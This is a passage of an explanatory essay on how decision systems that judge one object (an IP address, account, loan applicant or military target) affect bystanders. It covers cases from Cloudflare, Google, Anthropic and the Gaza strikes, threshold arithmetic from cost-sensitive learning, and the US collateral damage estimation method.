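# When a Decision System Judges One Thing and Its Action Affects Others

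## What does it mean for a decision to judge one thing and affect others?

A decision system is a combination of data, software and people that sorts cases into classes and acts on the result. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, website owners to block automated traffic, online companies to close abusive accounts, and armed forces to choose targets. The judgement concerns one thing, such as an applicant, an account or a suspect, but the action often affects people whom nobody judged. Whether the action was justified is therefore a separate question from whether the judgement was correct, though the people who build and test these systems mostly measure correctness.

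### From a score to a blocked reader

A website's defence against bots is a low-stakes example of the steps. An IP address is the number computers use to find each other on the internet. Website owners have long treated each address as one visitor, but this is now often wrong. IPv4, the older kind of address, allows only 4.3 billion combinations, so internet providers put many customers behind a single public address, which is called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied the consequences at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors.

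When a browser or program sends a request to a site, Cloudflare's models use the request's features to score how likely it is to come from a bot. The site's owner writes a filtering rule based on these scores. The rule needs a *decision threshold*, the probability above which the system acts, and where to set it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. One possible action is a rate limit, which caps how many requests the site accepts from an address in a given time. The limit affects everyone who shares that address, and they may number in the hundreds or thousands. They did not choose to share it and generally do not know that they do.

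Cloudflare's customers rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as other addresses. The scores don't account for this difference, since shared addresses had a similar share of bot traffic at the median (4.8% of requests against 4.7%) and about half the share on average (7% against 13.1%). According to Giotsas and Fayed, the likely reason is that legitimate traffic more easily triggers the customers' rules when many users share an address. A hypothetical cap of 100 requests a minute would be generous for one household but very tight for five hundred sharing an address.

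The *classified object* is the entity the system judges. Here it is the address, which the site's owner assumes is a single visitor. The models score individual requests, and the owner's rule then groups them by address, so the object is already broader than a single request before anyone acts. The *action* is whatever the system or its operator does in response, and the *footprint* is everyone and everything the action affects. A *bystander* is a person in the footprint whom the system did not classify, such as a subscriber who wants to read one page and shares an address with somebody's scraping program.

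Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that designers should treat prediction, decision and outcome as separate stages, because a system can predict accurately and still fail to improve the lives of the people it makes decisions about. When a decision also affects bystanders, the outcome stage includes people the prediction was not about.

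### Strikes, bans and loans

The same steps occur in military targeting, where much more is at stake. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender, a tool the Israeli military uses to score residents of Gaza for suspected membership of an armed group. The data reportedly include photos, cellular information, communication patterns and social media connections (Fortune, 2024). Officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target, and another tool alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often a family home. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, notes reports of authorised strikes that caused casualties among relatives who were present.

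When an online company closes an account, it judges the account or the account holder's conduct. But a family may keep its photographs there, or a firm may keep its working files there, and the closure takes these away from everyone who relied on them.

A lender scores one applicant for credit, but its decision can also affect people in the household whose finances are tied to the applicant's. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that refusing a loan to one family member can directly affect another's ability to repay their own loan.

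### Wrong about the object, or right and still harmful

When such a decision goes badly, critics and defenders tend to argue about whether the system "got it wrong", a phrase that covers two different failures. *Misclassification* is a wrong judgement about the classified object. Footprint harm is damage to bystanders, which can occur even when the judgement is correct.

A system can misclassify a person's account with no known harm to anyone else. In November 2026 Google disabled the account of a developer named Noah while he was trying to complete an identity check. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and attributed it to automated checks for hijacked accounts, which in rare cases produce false positives. A *false positive* is an object that a system flags even though it does not belong to the class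 the system is meant to detect. The account was a secondary one, Noah got it back within a day, and no harm to anyone else was reported.

The opposite happened in Austria in August 2022, when a court ordered internet providers to block 11 of Cloudflare's IP addresses to cut off 14 websites that copyright holders accused of infringement. The block also made thousands of other websites unreachable in Austria over two days, according to Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022). Those websites were blocked because they shared the same addresses, not because anyone had mistaken them for infringers.

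The air strike on Jabalya refugee camp on 31 October 2023 has the same structure, with deaths instead of lost connections. The Israeli military said it had killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander, and a large number of fighters with him. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* reports that AI-based audio tools had pinpointed his location. The UN human rights office's *Indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks during the conflict in Gaza* (OHCHR, 2024) verified 56 people killed, including 12 women and 23 children, and had information about 43 more. Ynetnews reports around 50 fighters killed besides Biari, and cites a later report by human rights organisations of more than 125 civilian deaths. These counts are inconsistent, but if the military was right about Biari in every detail, identifying him even more accurately would not have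 protected the 23 children. OHCHR makes the same distinction in legal terms, holding that the presence of one commander, or even of several combatants, does not make a whole neighbourhood a military objective.

Both failures can also occur together. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off access to its AI model Claude for Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that 60 employees could not do their usual work, that access was restored after 15 hours, and that the only explanation was an apparent false positive. The OECD incident database entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), also treats the suspension as a mistake and classes the harm as indirect but material. If one employee had really broken the usage policy, the judgement about that employee would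 have been correct, but the other staff would still have lost the same 15 hours.

The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. A better model makes fewer wrong judgements, but it protects bystanders only to the extent that it leads to fewer actions. A narrower action affects less each time it is taken, but it doesn't change the error rate. Google describes a narrower action for people who misuse Gemini, its AI model. According to Sharma, the company's standard approach is to warn the user and then disable Gemini without affecting the rest of the account.

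### What the usual scores count

A classifier's results fall into four groups. True positives are objects it correctly flagged, and false positives are objects it wrongly flagged. False negatives are objects it should have flagged but didn't, and true negatives are objects it correctly left unflagged. *Precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged objects that were correctly flagged.

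These numbers don't count the other people a decision affects. Suppose a company bans 100 accounts for spam, and 95 of them did send spam, so precision is 95%. If four people use each account and the system judged only one of them, the bans also affect 300 bystanders, 285 of whom used accounts that the company judged correctly. With forty users per account, there would be 3,900 bystanders, and precision would still be 95%.

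Researchers know about this gap and usually set it aside on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues observe that standard evaluation treats individual decisions as separate and adds them up, partly by assuming that a decision about one person does not change the outcome for another. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) lists this among its assumptions and names settings where it fails, such as when hiring one candidate rules out hiring the next. The simplification is reasonable for many questions about a classifier, but it can't be used to measure the size of a footprint because it sets the effect on others to zero.

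### How a footprint outgrows its object

The plainest way a decision affects others is through their physical nearness to its target. A weapon affects whoever is within its radius. The Jabalya strike flattened at least 2,500 square metres, destroying 10 structures and damaging at least 10 more.

A decision can also affect people who are nowhere near its target but share a resource with it. Cloudflare compares blocking an IP address to halting all mail to a skyscraper because of one tenant. The people cut off may live in different towns and share only a provider. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address* found that putting reused addresses on blocklists, which network operators use to refuse traffic from suspect addresses, can shut out as many as 78 users for as long as 44 days. Acting against a shared account can also affect its other users, though on a smaller scale.

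A decision about one person can affect others in the household through legal and financial ties. Refusing a loan, stopping a benefit or detaining a parent affects people who pool their income with that person or depend on that person's care. Mitchell and colleagues note that tools used in the criminal courts usually predict only whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, whereas a human decision-maker may also ask whether the defendant is somebody's caretaker. Detention would immediately affect a child in the defendant's care, but the prediction does not account for the child.

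Dependence on a service is the hardest to see from outside, because it comes from what people have built on the service that the action removes. Belo's staff had put their daily work into Claude's integrations and conversation histories. Another developer whom Sharma quotes, Ed Andersen, said that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income, which in turn got his YouTube channel suspended from the programme that pays its creators. Andersen mentioned no one else who was affected, but the freeze disrupted parts of his own affairs well beyond the payment that triggered it.

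Several of these links can operate at once, as when a family shares a home, an internet connection and a bank account. They also differ in how much an operator could find out beforehand. A lender can ask who lives with an applicant, but Cloudflare argues that no one can reliably count the websites behind an IP address, because that would mean checking every name on the internet, from every location, at every moment. In every case, how much else the action affects depends on the object's surroundings, which the data behind the score may not describe.

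An action's footprint can include benefits as well as harm. If a hypothetical forum bans a member who has been harassing others, the people he harassed are bystanders who benefit from the ban. A loan to one member of a household may keep the whole household housed. An account of the wider effects that leaves out such gains will count against every action, including those that protect people.

In the reverse case, a system judges a group and treats an individual accordingly, as when an insurer charges a careful driver more because of the neighbourhood's accident record. The insurer has judged the driver, though poorly, while a bystander is affected without being judged at all. The two cases can look alike when one rule covers everybody at a shared address, but the site owner in the example above had drawn no conclusion about the other subscribers and probably did not know they existed.

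### A problem with many names

A *side effect* is a change the action causes that is not part of its stated goal. It differs from an *externality*, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) illustrates a harmful externality with self-driving cars whose software puts too much weight on the safety of passengers, who own the car or pay for the ride, and so shifts risk onto pedestrians.

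The same event is usually both a side effect and an externality, but not always. If a site's rate limit also slows the owner's own browsing, that is a side effect but not an externality. An externality can also be intended. Human Rights Watch cites media reports in which current and former intelligence analysts describe "power targets" in Gaza, civilian structures attacked to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, and by that account it was the purpose of the attack.

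Several fields study how a decision about one thing affects others, but they use different terms. Military planners use the term collateral damage and forecast it before a strike in a *collateral damage estimate*. Network engineers write about overblocking and collateral effects. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, *interference* means that treating one unit changes the outcome of another; *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) also uses "spillover". AI safety researchers write about side effects, and some propose an *impact measure*, a numerical penalty added to an AI agent's objective for the changes the agent makes to the world.

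The economists' term "externality" has spread furthest. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) applies it to harms that a check of an algorithm's inputs and outputs will miss, such as the congestion that navigation apps worsen for all drivers, including those who never installed one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) extends it to an "externality of action" for AI systems that act on their own. These literatures seldom cite one another, so a reader who searches for only one of the terms will miss most of the work.

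## Why can an accurate classifier still lead to a harmful decision?

A short calculation shows how far harm to bystanders can change the decision that a classifier's score seems to support.

### The threshold with bystanders in it

Suppose a system can either act on an object or leave it alone. Let *p* be the probability that the object is what the system suspects, *b* the benefit of acting if it is, and *c* the cost to the object if it isn't. If leaving the object alone is worth zero, acting is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive when

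*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Now let *h* be the expected harm to bystanders. For the moment, assume that they suffer it whether or not the judgement about the object was correct. Acting is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *h*, which is positive when

*p* > (*c* + *h*) / (*b* + *c*).

With illustrative values of *b* = 10 and *c* = 30, and no bystanders, the system should act when *p* is above 0.75. The threshold rises to 0.85 if *h* is 4, and to 1.05 if *h* is 12, which is higher than any probability can be. Whenever *h* exceeds *b*, no probability justifies the action, because even if the judgement is certain to be correct, the harm *h* is greater than the benefit *b*.

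A better classifier can't fix this. Perfect accuracy removes (1 − *p*)*c*, the expected loss from being wrong about the object, and leaves *b* − *h*. When *h* is 12, even a perfectly accurate system loses 2 every time it acts.

The same formula gives a *break-even harm*, the largest *h* at which acting is still worthwhile. It equals *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is 6 at *p* = 0.9, 8 at *p* = 0.95 and 10 at *p* = 1. Greater accuracy therefore justifies somewhat more harm to bystanders, but never more than *b*.

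Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that using algorithmic predictions in jailing decisions could reduce every category of crime. But they add that realising such gains requires "specifying the scope of payoff functions". A payoff function assigns a value to each outcome, and specifying its scope includes deciding whose gains and losses count.

### Where cost-sensitive learning puts the harm

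The rule belongs to cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with mistakes of unequal cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard treatment. A cost matrix lists the cost of each prediction for each possible truth, and the best prediction is the one with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the most probable one. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost so much. The method is now routine, and the documentation for scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, includes a worked example of tuning a threshold to such costs.

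A common shortcut doesn't work for bystanders, however. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. This assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. A designer who wants to include bystanders might add *h* to the cost of a false positive, which gives (*c* + *h*)/(*b* + *c* + *h*). With the same invented values, the results are too low:

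| Harm to bystanders (*h*) | Threshold if every action causes *h* | Threshold if only mistakes cause *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 12 | none (1.05) | 0.81 |

The shortcut always gives a threshold below 1, however large *h* becomes, so some score will always seem to justify the action. It treats footprint harm as a kind of misclassification and leaves out the harm that correct actions cause.

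Elkan's full matrix can include that harm, though he regards the result as abnormal. One of his "reasonableness" conditions is that labelling an object wrongly should cost more than labelling it correctly. When *h* is 12, acting on a true positive has a net cost of 2 and leaving it alone costs nothing, which breaks the condition. Leaving the object alone is then at least as good whether or not it is positive, so Elkan advises never predicting the positive class for such a matrix. For him, predicting a class means acting as if it were true. When bystanders are involved, it helps to separate prediction from action, since an operator can be certain that an account sends spam and still have good reason not to close it.

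Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. In a German credit dataset, the published matrix assigns a bank a cost of 1 for rejecting a good applicant and 0 for rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. He recommends measuring everything from the agent's position before the decision. But a bank that looks only at its own position will find that *h* is zero for every loan, because the harm falls on bystanders. That harm needs the same kind of baseline, which is how the bystanders would have fared without the action.

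Antibiotic prescribing shows why the baseline matters. Using an antibiotic encourages resistant bacteria, so the drug may no longer work for future patients, who are the bystanders here. *Influencing Primary Care Antibiotic Prescription Behavior Using Financial Incentives* includes this harm in a planner's objective, but subtracts it only when the patient gains no antibacterial benefit from the drug. In the model in *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse* (Diamant, Baruch and colleagues, 2021), every use depletes the drug's effectiveness, including the uses that patients need. Leaving out the harm from necessary uses is defensible if those patients would have received the drug later anyway, because the early prescription then adds little harm. Otherwise, the objective omits harm that a correct prescription does to future patients.

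### Same score, different footprints

Costs often vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* uses a separate threshold for each record to handle such cases.

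Harm to bystanders should be treated the same way. Suppose two accounts both score 0.9, with *b* and *c* as before. One has an occasional guest user (*h* = 1), and a small firm depends on the other (*h* = 9). The thresholds for closing them are 0.775 and 0.975, so the system should close the guest's account, for a gain of 5, and leave the firm's open.

If the system uses the average *h* of 5 for both accounts, each closure appears to gain 1, so it closes both. The real results are a gain of 5 and a loss of 3, for a total gain of 2, whereas closing only the guest's account would have gained 5. An auditor who compared total predicted harm with total actual harm would miss the problem, because both totals are 10. The average can also make a system too cautious. If the firm's *h* were 13, the average would be 7, and the system would leave both accounts open and miss the gain of 5 from closing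 the guest's.

Small errors in *h* matter much less than large ones. Doubling the error doubles the shift in the threshold. If scores are evenly spread, this roughly doubles both the number of cases affected and the average loss on each, so the total loss roughly quadruples. Kulynych and colleagues find the same pattern in a more general model, where a provider optimises its estimate of social benefit instead of the actual benefit. For the utility functions they study, the shortfall grows approximately with the square of the error when the error is small. A provider that omits non-users altogether may be making a large error.

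Designers also have to decide when to include these costs. *Predict then optimize or predict and optimize* classifies methods by whether they bring in costs before, during or after training. Elkan recommends training the classifier on the data as they are, then applying the costs to its probability estimates. This works well for costs to bystanders because the number of people in a building or behind an address can change within hours, and an operator can update a threshold without retraining the classifier.

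### Choosing between a wide and a narrow action

So far the operator has had to choose between one action and doing nothing. Most operators have several actions available, and the same rule applies to them. The operator works out the value of each action, counts doing nothing as zero, and chooses the option with the highest value.

Suppose a site suspects that a shared address is the source of an attack, with *p* = 0.9. Blocking the whole address has *b* = 10, *c* = 30 and *h* = 12, so it is worth 9 − 3 − 12 = −6. Requiring an extra check on suspicious requests is narrower. It stops less of the attack (*b* = 6), but it harms a wrongly suspected visitor less (*c* = 10) and barely affects anyone else (*h* = 1), so it is worth 5.4 − 1 − 1 = 3.4. The probability is the same for both actions, so the site doesn't need a more accurate classifier to find the better one.

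An action can also pass its own threshold and still be the wrong choice. If the block's *h* were only 4, its threshold would be 0.85, and at *p* = 0.9 it would be worth 2. A system that tested only the block would choose it, even though the narrower check would be worth 3.4. With these values, the check is the best option when *p* is between about 0.69 and 0.96. Above that range, the block is the best option because its larger benefit outweighs its wider harm.

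Oonsivilai, Mo and colleagues (2018), in *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing*, studied antibiotic choice at a children's hospital in Cambodia. Doctors treating a bloodstream infection can't wait the three or four days that a laboratory culture usually takes. They can start with ceftriaxone, the usual drug there, or with a carbapenem, a reserve drug that hospitals try to protect from resistance. The researchers trained models on data from 243 patients to predict whether ceftriaxone would fail. With a threshold of 0.21, their model identified all 15 resistant infections in the test data, but it would also have given the reserve drug unnecessarily to 14 of the 33 children whose infections ceftriaxone could treat. A low threshold makes sense for the child being treated, who may die if the first drug fails. The main reason for a higher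 threshold is to keep the reserve drug effective for future patients.

### When to study the footprint instead of the object

Operators have limited money for improving decisions, and most of it tends to go into prediction. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares that investment with expanding access to a programme. Its main model gives a ratio of the gain from a little more access to the gain from a little more predictive power. The ratio equals the square root of the share of variance the predictor explains, divided by the share of people the programme can reach. If the predictor explains 1% of the variance and the programme can reach 1% of people, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.01, or 10, so expanding access is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as improving prediction. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*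 (2025) applies the same kind of ratio to screening capacity.

Perdomo limits these results to goods, such as vaccines and tutoring, that help most of the people who receive them. He expects the analysis to differ for interventions that can do harm, because prediction can then also identify people to leave alone. His numbers therefore don't carry over to bans or air strikes. But where he compares better prediction with wider access, we can compare better prediction with better knowledge of the action's footprint.

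Suppose, again hypothetically, that acting on an object harms no bystanders in 80% of cases and causes harm of 20 in the other 20%. The average *h* is 4, and the operator can't tell the cases apart. It could pay to find out *h* before acting, or it could pay for a perfect classifier and continue to use the average. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 30, the average value per object is:

| Policy | Initial score 0.90 | Initial score 0.95 |
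|---|---|---|
| Act on every object | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Find out *h* first | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Use a perfect classifier | 5.4 | 5.7 |

At an accuracy of 0.90, making the classifier perfect improves the decision more than learning *h* does, but at 0.95 learning *h* helps more because few mistakes about the object remain. The comparison also overstates the case for improving the classifier, since perfect accuracy is rarely achievable, while a lender can learn something about a household by asking.

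Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. At a score of 0.95 the break-even harm is 8, so if *h* never exceeds 5, the operator has no reason to find out its exact value. If *h* exceeds *b* in every case, a better classifier doesn't help, because the operator shouldn't take the action anyway. Studying the footprint is most useful when scores are already high and *h* ranges from well below the break-even point to well above it. Sometimes the information is impractical to obtain, as Cloudflare argues about counting the websites behind an address. A narrower action may then be the only improvement available.

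### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats *h* as the same whether or not the suspicion is correct. Often it isn't. Closing a harasser's account helps the other members of a forum, but closing an innocent member's account may deprive them of a friend. Write *h*₁ for the harm to bystanders when the suspicion is correct and *h*₀ for the harm when it is wrong. The threshold becomes

(*c* + *h*₀) / (*b* − *h*₁ + *c* + *h*₀),

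provided *b* is larger than *h*₁. If the forum's members gain 4 from a correct ban (*h*₁ = −4) and lose 4 from a wrong one, the threshold is about 0.71, lower than if they did not exist. If bystanders lose 8 when the suspicion is correct and 4 when it is wrong, it is about 0.94. An early version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the general formula, with a separate payoff for each of the four combinations of action and truth.

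Harm can also rise with the score or with whatever else triggers the action, as it seems to with rate limits on shared addresses. If objects scoring 0.85 are mostly single-user accounts with *h* = 1, and those scoring 0.95 are mostly large shared accounts with *h* = 15, then acting is worth 3 at the lower score and −7 at the higher one. The operator should then act only on the objects it is less sure about, which no single threshold can achieve.

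*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* points out that the cases with known costs are not representative of all cases, which makes *h* still harder to estimate from data. A company that hears from bystanders only after it closes an account learns nothing about the footprints of accounts it left open.

If *h* is uncertain, an operator who cares only about averages can use its expected value. This treats a certain harm of 4 the same as a one-in-five chance of 20, though many people would not. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) instead guards against the worst of several possible cost matrices. In the example, the worst case is *h* = 20, so the operator would never act. How reasonable that is depends on how plausible the worst case is.

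A negative *h* means that bystanders gain on balance. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* mentions that property development can raise the value of neighbouring homes and foreclosure can lower it. With *h* = −4, the threshold in the running example drops to 0.65. If bystanders gain more than 30, the threshold drops below zero, and a system following the rule would act even against an object that is certainly innocent, because others benefit. Most people would reject that result, which is one reason to consider caps and prohibitions instead of a summed cost.

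*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a cost-based threshold also requires *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 90% of the objects scored at 0.9 belong to the class. Many classifiers rank objects well without being calibrated. The model Oonsivilai and colleagues preferred ranked infections well but was overconfident, and the two standard corrections they tried did not help. If only 80% of the objects scored at 0.9 belong to the class, then with *h* = 4 an action that appears to gain 2 actually loses 2.

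Evaluating each decision separately and adding up the values can also give the wrong total. The 2018 version notes that threshold rules are of limited use when the value of one action depends on what happens to others. Suppose a village has two internet connections, and blocking either one causes harm of 2 because people switch to the other. At *p* = 0.9, each block on its own is worth 4 after subtracting that harm. Blocking both leaves people with no connection and causes harm of 40, so the two blocks together are worth −28.

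Finally, the person who sets the threshold may have no reason to count *h* in full. Diamant and colleagues modelled two physicians who share a stock of antibiotic effectiveness, each trying to do the best for their own present and future patients. As long as enough effectiveness remains, the best policy for all patients together is to treat only those with a very high probability of bacterial infection. The researchers proved that the physicians always prescribe more than this in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

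The proposed remedy is to give the physicians less information. If a fever of 39 °C makes infection nearly certain, a doctor who sees 38.9 °C will be strongly tempted to treat. A doctor who sees only "below 39" will be less tempted, because that group includes many patients who probably have no infection. The rule "treat only the high group" is then stable when the difference in infection probability between the high and low groups is at least as large as the overall probability of infection. Here a more precise prediction leads to a worse decision because the physician does not bear all the consequences of treating.

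### If the harms share no common scale

One objection is that *b*, *c* and *h* have no shared unit. They stand for a military advantage, a wrongly accused man's death and the deaths of his neighbours' children, and giving them values of 10, 30 and 12 may make a moral judgement look like a measurement. Whoever sets these values can also set them to produce the decision they want.

One reply is that any threshold already implies such numbers. Oonsivilai and colleagues could not put a price on future resistance, so they worked backwards from a threshold that seemed clinically reasonable. Their threshold of 0.21 implied a willingness to pay US$200 to avoid one unnecessary course of the reserve drug. In the running example, an operator who accepts *b* = 10 and *c* = 30 but refuses to put a number on *h* leaves the threshold at 0.75, which amounts to setting *h* to zero.

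This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that the trade-off remains even if one avoids the number, but not that the implied number is right, or that the person who chose the threshold was weighing one outcome against another at all. A commander who refuses to bomb a hospital may be following a rule, and it would misdescribe the refusal to infer from it how much of one outcome the commander would trade for another.

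Some actions can be compared without a common scale. If two actions achieve the same benefit and one does less harm to both the object and the bystanders, the less harmful one is better under any weighting. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea, called Pareto dominance, to disputes over college admissions. Committee members may disagree about how to trade academic preparation against diversity, but they should all reject a policy if another feasible one does better on both. The narrow action in the earlier example does not dominate the wide one, because it achieves less, so choosing between them still requires judging how much the lost benefit matters.

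A decision can also rest on a rough comparison instead of a precise value. *Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use* recommends starting from the smallest resistance cost that would change the verdict on a programme. For a harmful action, the equivalent is to ask whether the harm to bystanders is clearly above or below the break-even point. If that point is 6, people who put *h* at 1 and at 5 can agree to act. People who put it at 4 and at 9 can't, and no classifier will supply the values or facts they disagree about. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* shows how to build a hybrid classifier that performs at least as well as the best available one under any misclassification costs. Engineers can therefore finish the classifier before anyone has settled the costs, but someone must settle them before the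 system acts.

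## How do armed forces account for the people around a target?

Armed forces try to estimate the harm to bystanders, the *h* in the threshold formula, before they strike. The United States has released enough of its method to show the reasoning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015) is an instruction on how American forces should estimate collateral damage, which is harm to people and objects that would not themselves be lawful targets. Newer editions have replaced this one and changed at least one important rule.

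### Identifying the target is someone else's job

The method consists of five questions that someone must answer before an attack:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or serious hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
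5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The first question concerns the object being classified, and the others concern the footprint and who may accept it. The analyst who estimates collateral damage only confirms that somebody else has identified the target, and stops if nobody has. The Joint Chiefs reworded the first question in 2015 to make this division of labour clearer.

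This division assigns a specialist to bystanders, who starts after the classifier has finished, so any mistake about the target carries over into the specialist's estimate. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". This qualifies the argument that judging the target accurately isn't enough, because in American experience misjudging it has apparently caused much of the damage. However, the footnote gives no figures, and it may partly reflect what people report as an incident. If a commander approves a strike expecting five civilian casualties and five occur, the system has worked as designed, so people may not report the strike as an incident.

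To answer the second question, analysts need to know what surrounds the target. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, for example by storing weapons in a school. Analysts also look for buildings missing from the list, and treat every structure as relevant unless it is clearly uninhabitable. Commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old, though a senior commander may extend this limit to 180 days if nothing suggests the area has changed.

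### How the hazard area shrinks

For each weapon, specialists publish a *collateral effects radius*, the distance within which the risk to bystanders is higher than a set limit. Analysts draw a *collateral hazard area* by measuring this radius outwards from the edge of the target or from the point of aim. At the first three levels of analysis, the limit is a 10% chance of a serious wound to someone standing unprotected in the open. A person just outside the area still faces some risk, which the military has decided to accept.

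The analysis has up to five levels:

| Level | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|
| 1 | The target's surroundings, using one radius that covers almost any conventional American weapon |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general |
| 3 | The particular weapon proposed |
| 4 | That weapon under tighter restrictions, and how well nearby buildings would withstand it |
| 5 | The number of civilian casualties to expect |

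At each of the first four levels, the analyst checks whether any protected person or object lies inside the hazard area. If not, the estimate is "low", the analysis ends, and the attack may go ahead under that level's restrictions. If so, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the attack usually make the hazard area smaller.

The method searches for a narrower action, like replacing the block on an address with an extra check. But the analyst stops at the first option judged safe for the surroundings, which may not be the least harmful one. The Joint Chiefs justify this by saying that each added restriction makes the attack more dangerous for the forces carrying it out and more likely to fail. They describe the method as a way to balance those two risks against the risk to civilians.

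For most of this process, nobody counts people. The test is whether a building near the target is inside the area, so a building with forty residents gets the same result as one with four.

### Counting people at level 5

Analysts count people only when the first four levels have not produced a low estimate, or when the target has a feature that requires a count. Such features include a civilian use alongside the military one, civilians whom the enemy has placed there as human shields, and chemical or environmental hazards that a different attack could not avoid. For each affected building, the estimate is

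casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor).

The casualty factor is 1 for buildings close to the explosion and 0.25 for those reached only by the outer half of the effects radius. Tables give the number of people for each type of building by day, at night and during special events. A commander on the ground with better information can use it instead of the tables.

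Here is an invented example, with a school and a block of flats near a target:

| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft (day / night) | Casualty factor | Casualties (day / night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 10,000 | 20 / 0 | 0.25 | 50 / 0 |
| Flats | 6,000 | 2 / 6 | 0.25 | 3 / 9 |
| Total | | | | 53 / 9 |

In the 2015 edition, the commander compares these totals with the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value* (NCV), a number in the rules for the operation. If at least one total is no higher than the NCV, the estimate is "low" and the attack may take place, but only at a time whose total is within that limit. If every total is higher, the estimate is "high" and the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated it.

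With an NCV of 10, the attack in the example gets a "low" estimate and the restriction "night attack only", which would spare the school's pupils. But "low" now covers nine expected casualties, whereas earlier in the process it meant that no protected object was in the hazard area. With an NCV of zero, any estimate above zero would go to a higher authority, because analysts round fractions up to the next whole number.

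The NCV resembles a limit on *h*, but exceeding it changes who decides on the strike rather than forbidding it. Even when the total is below the NCV, the commander still has to answer the legal question of whether the harm is proportionate. The Joint Chiefs also warn against presenting a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count".

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several things the method does not cover. It assumes that weapons work as designed, so it leaves out malfunctions and unknown delivery errors. It leaves out people whose presence nobody could reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It also leaves out secondary explosions, in which an attack sets off fuel or ammunition at the scene, because analysts can't predict them consistently.

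Each of these omissions can only make the estimate lower than the real harm. Other parts of the method raise the estimate, because specialists round the effects radii up and the population tables use maximum densities. It is therefore impossible to tell from the rules whether the method overestimates or underestimates harm overall, or by how much. Finding out requires comparing estimates with what actually happened.

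When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew can make a *field estimate*, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs say this is a degraded form of the method and creates more risk. Many weapons that fire directly at what the operator sees need no formal estimate, though the laws of war still apply.

Two of the exclusions applied at once in an American strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017. According to the Pentagon's findings, as reported by the trade publication Defense Daily, the bomb killed its targets, two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. It also set off explosives that Islamic State had placed there, and more than 100 civilians died. The Americans had identified the snipers correctly, but bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating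 officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known.

### The rise and removal of the cut-off

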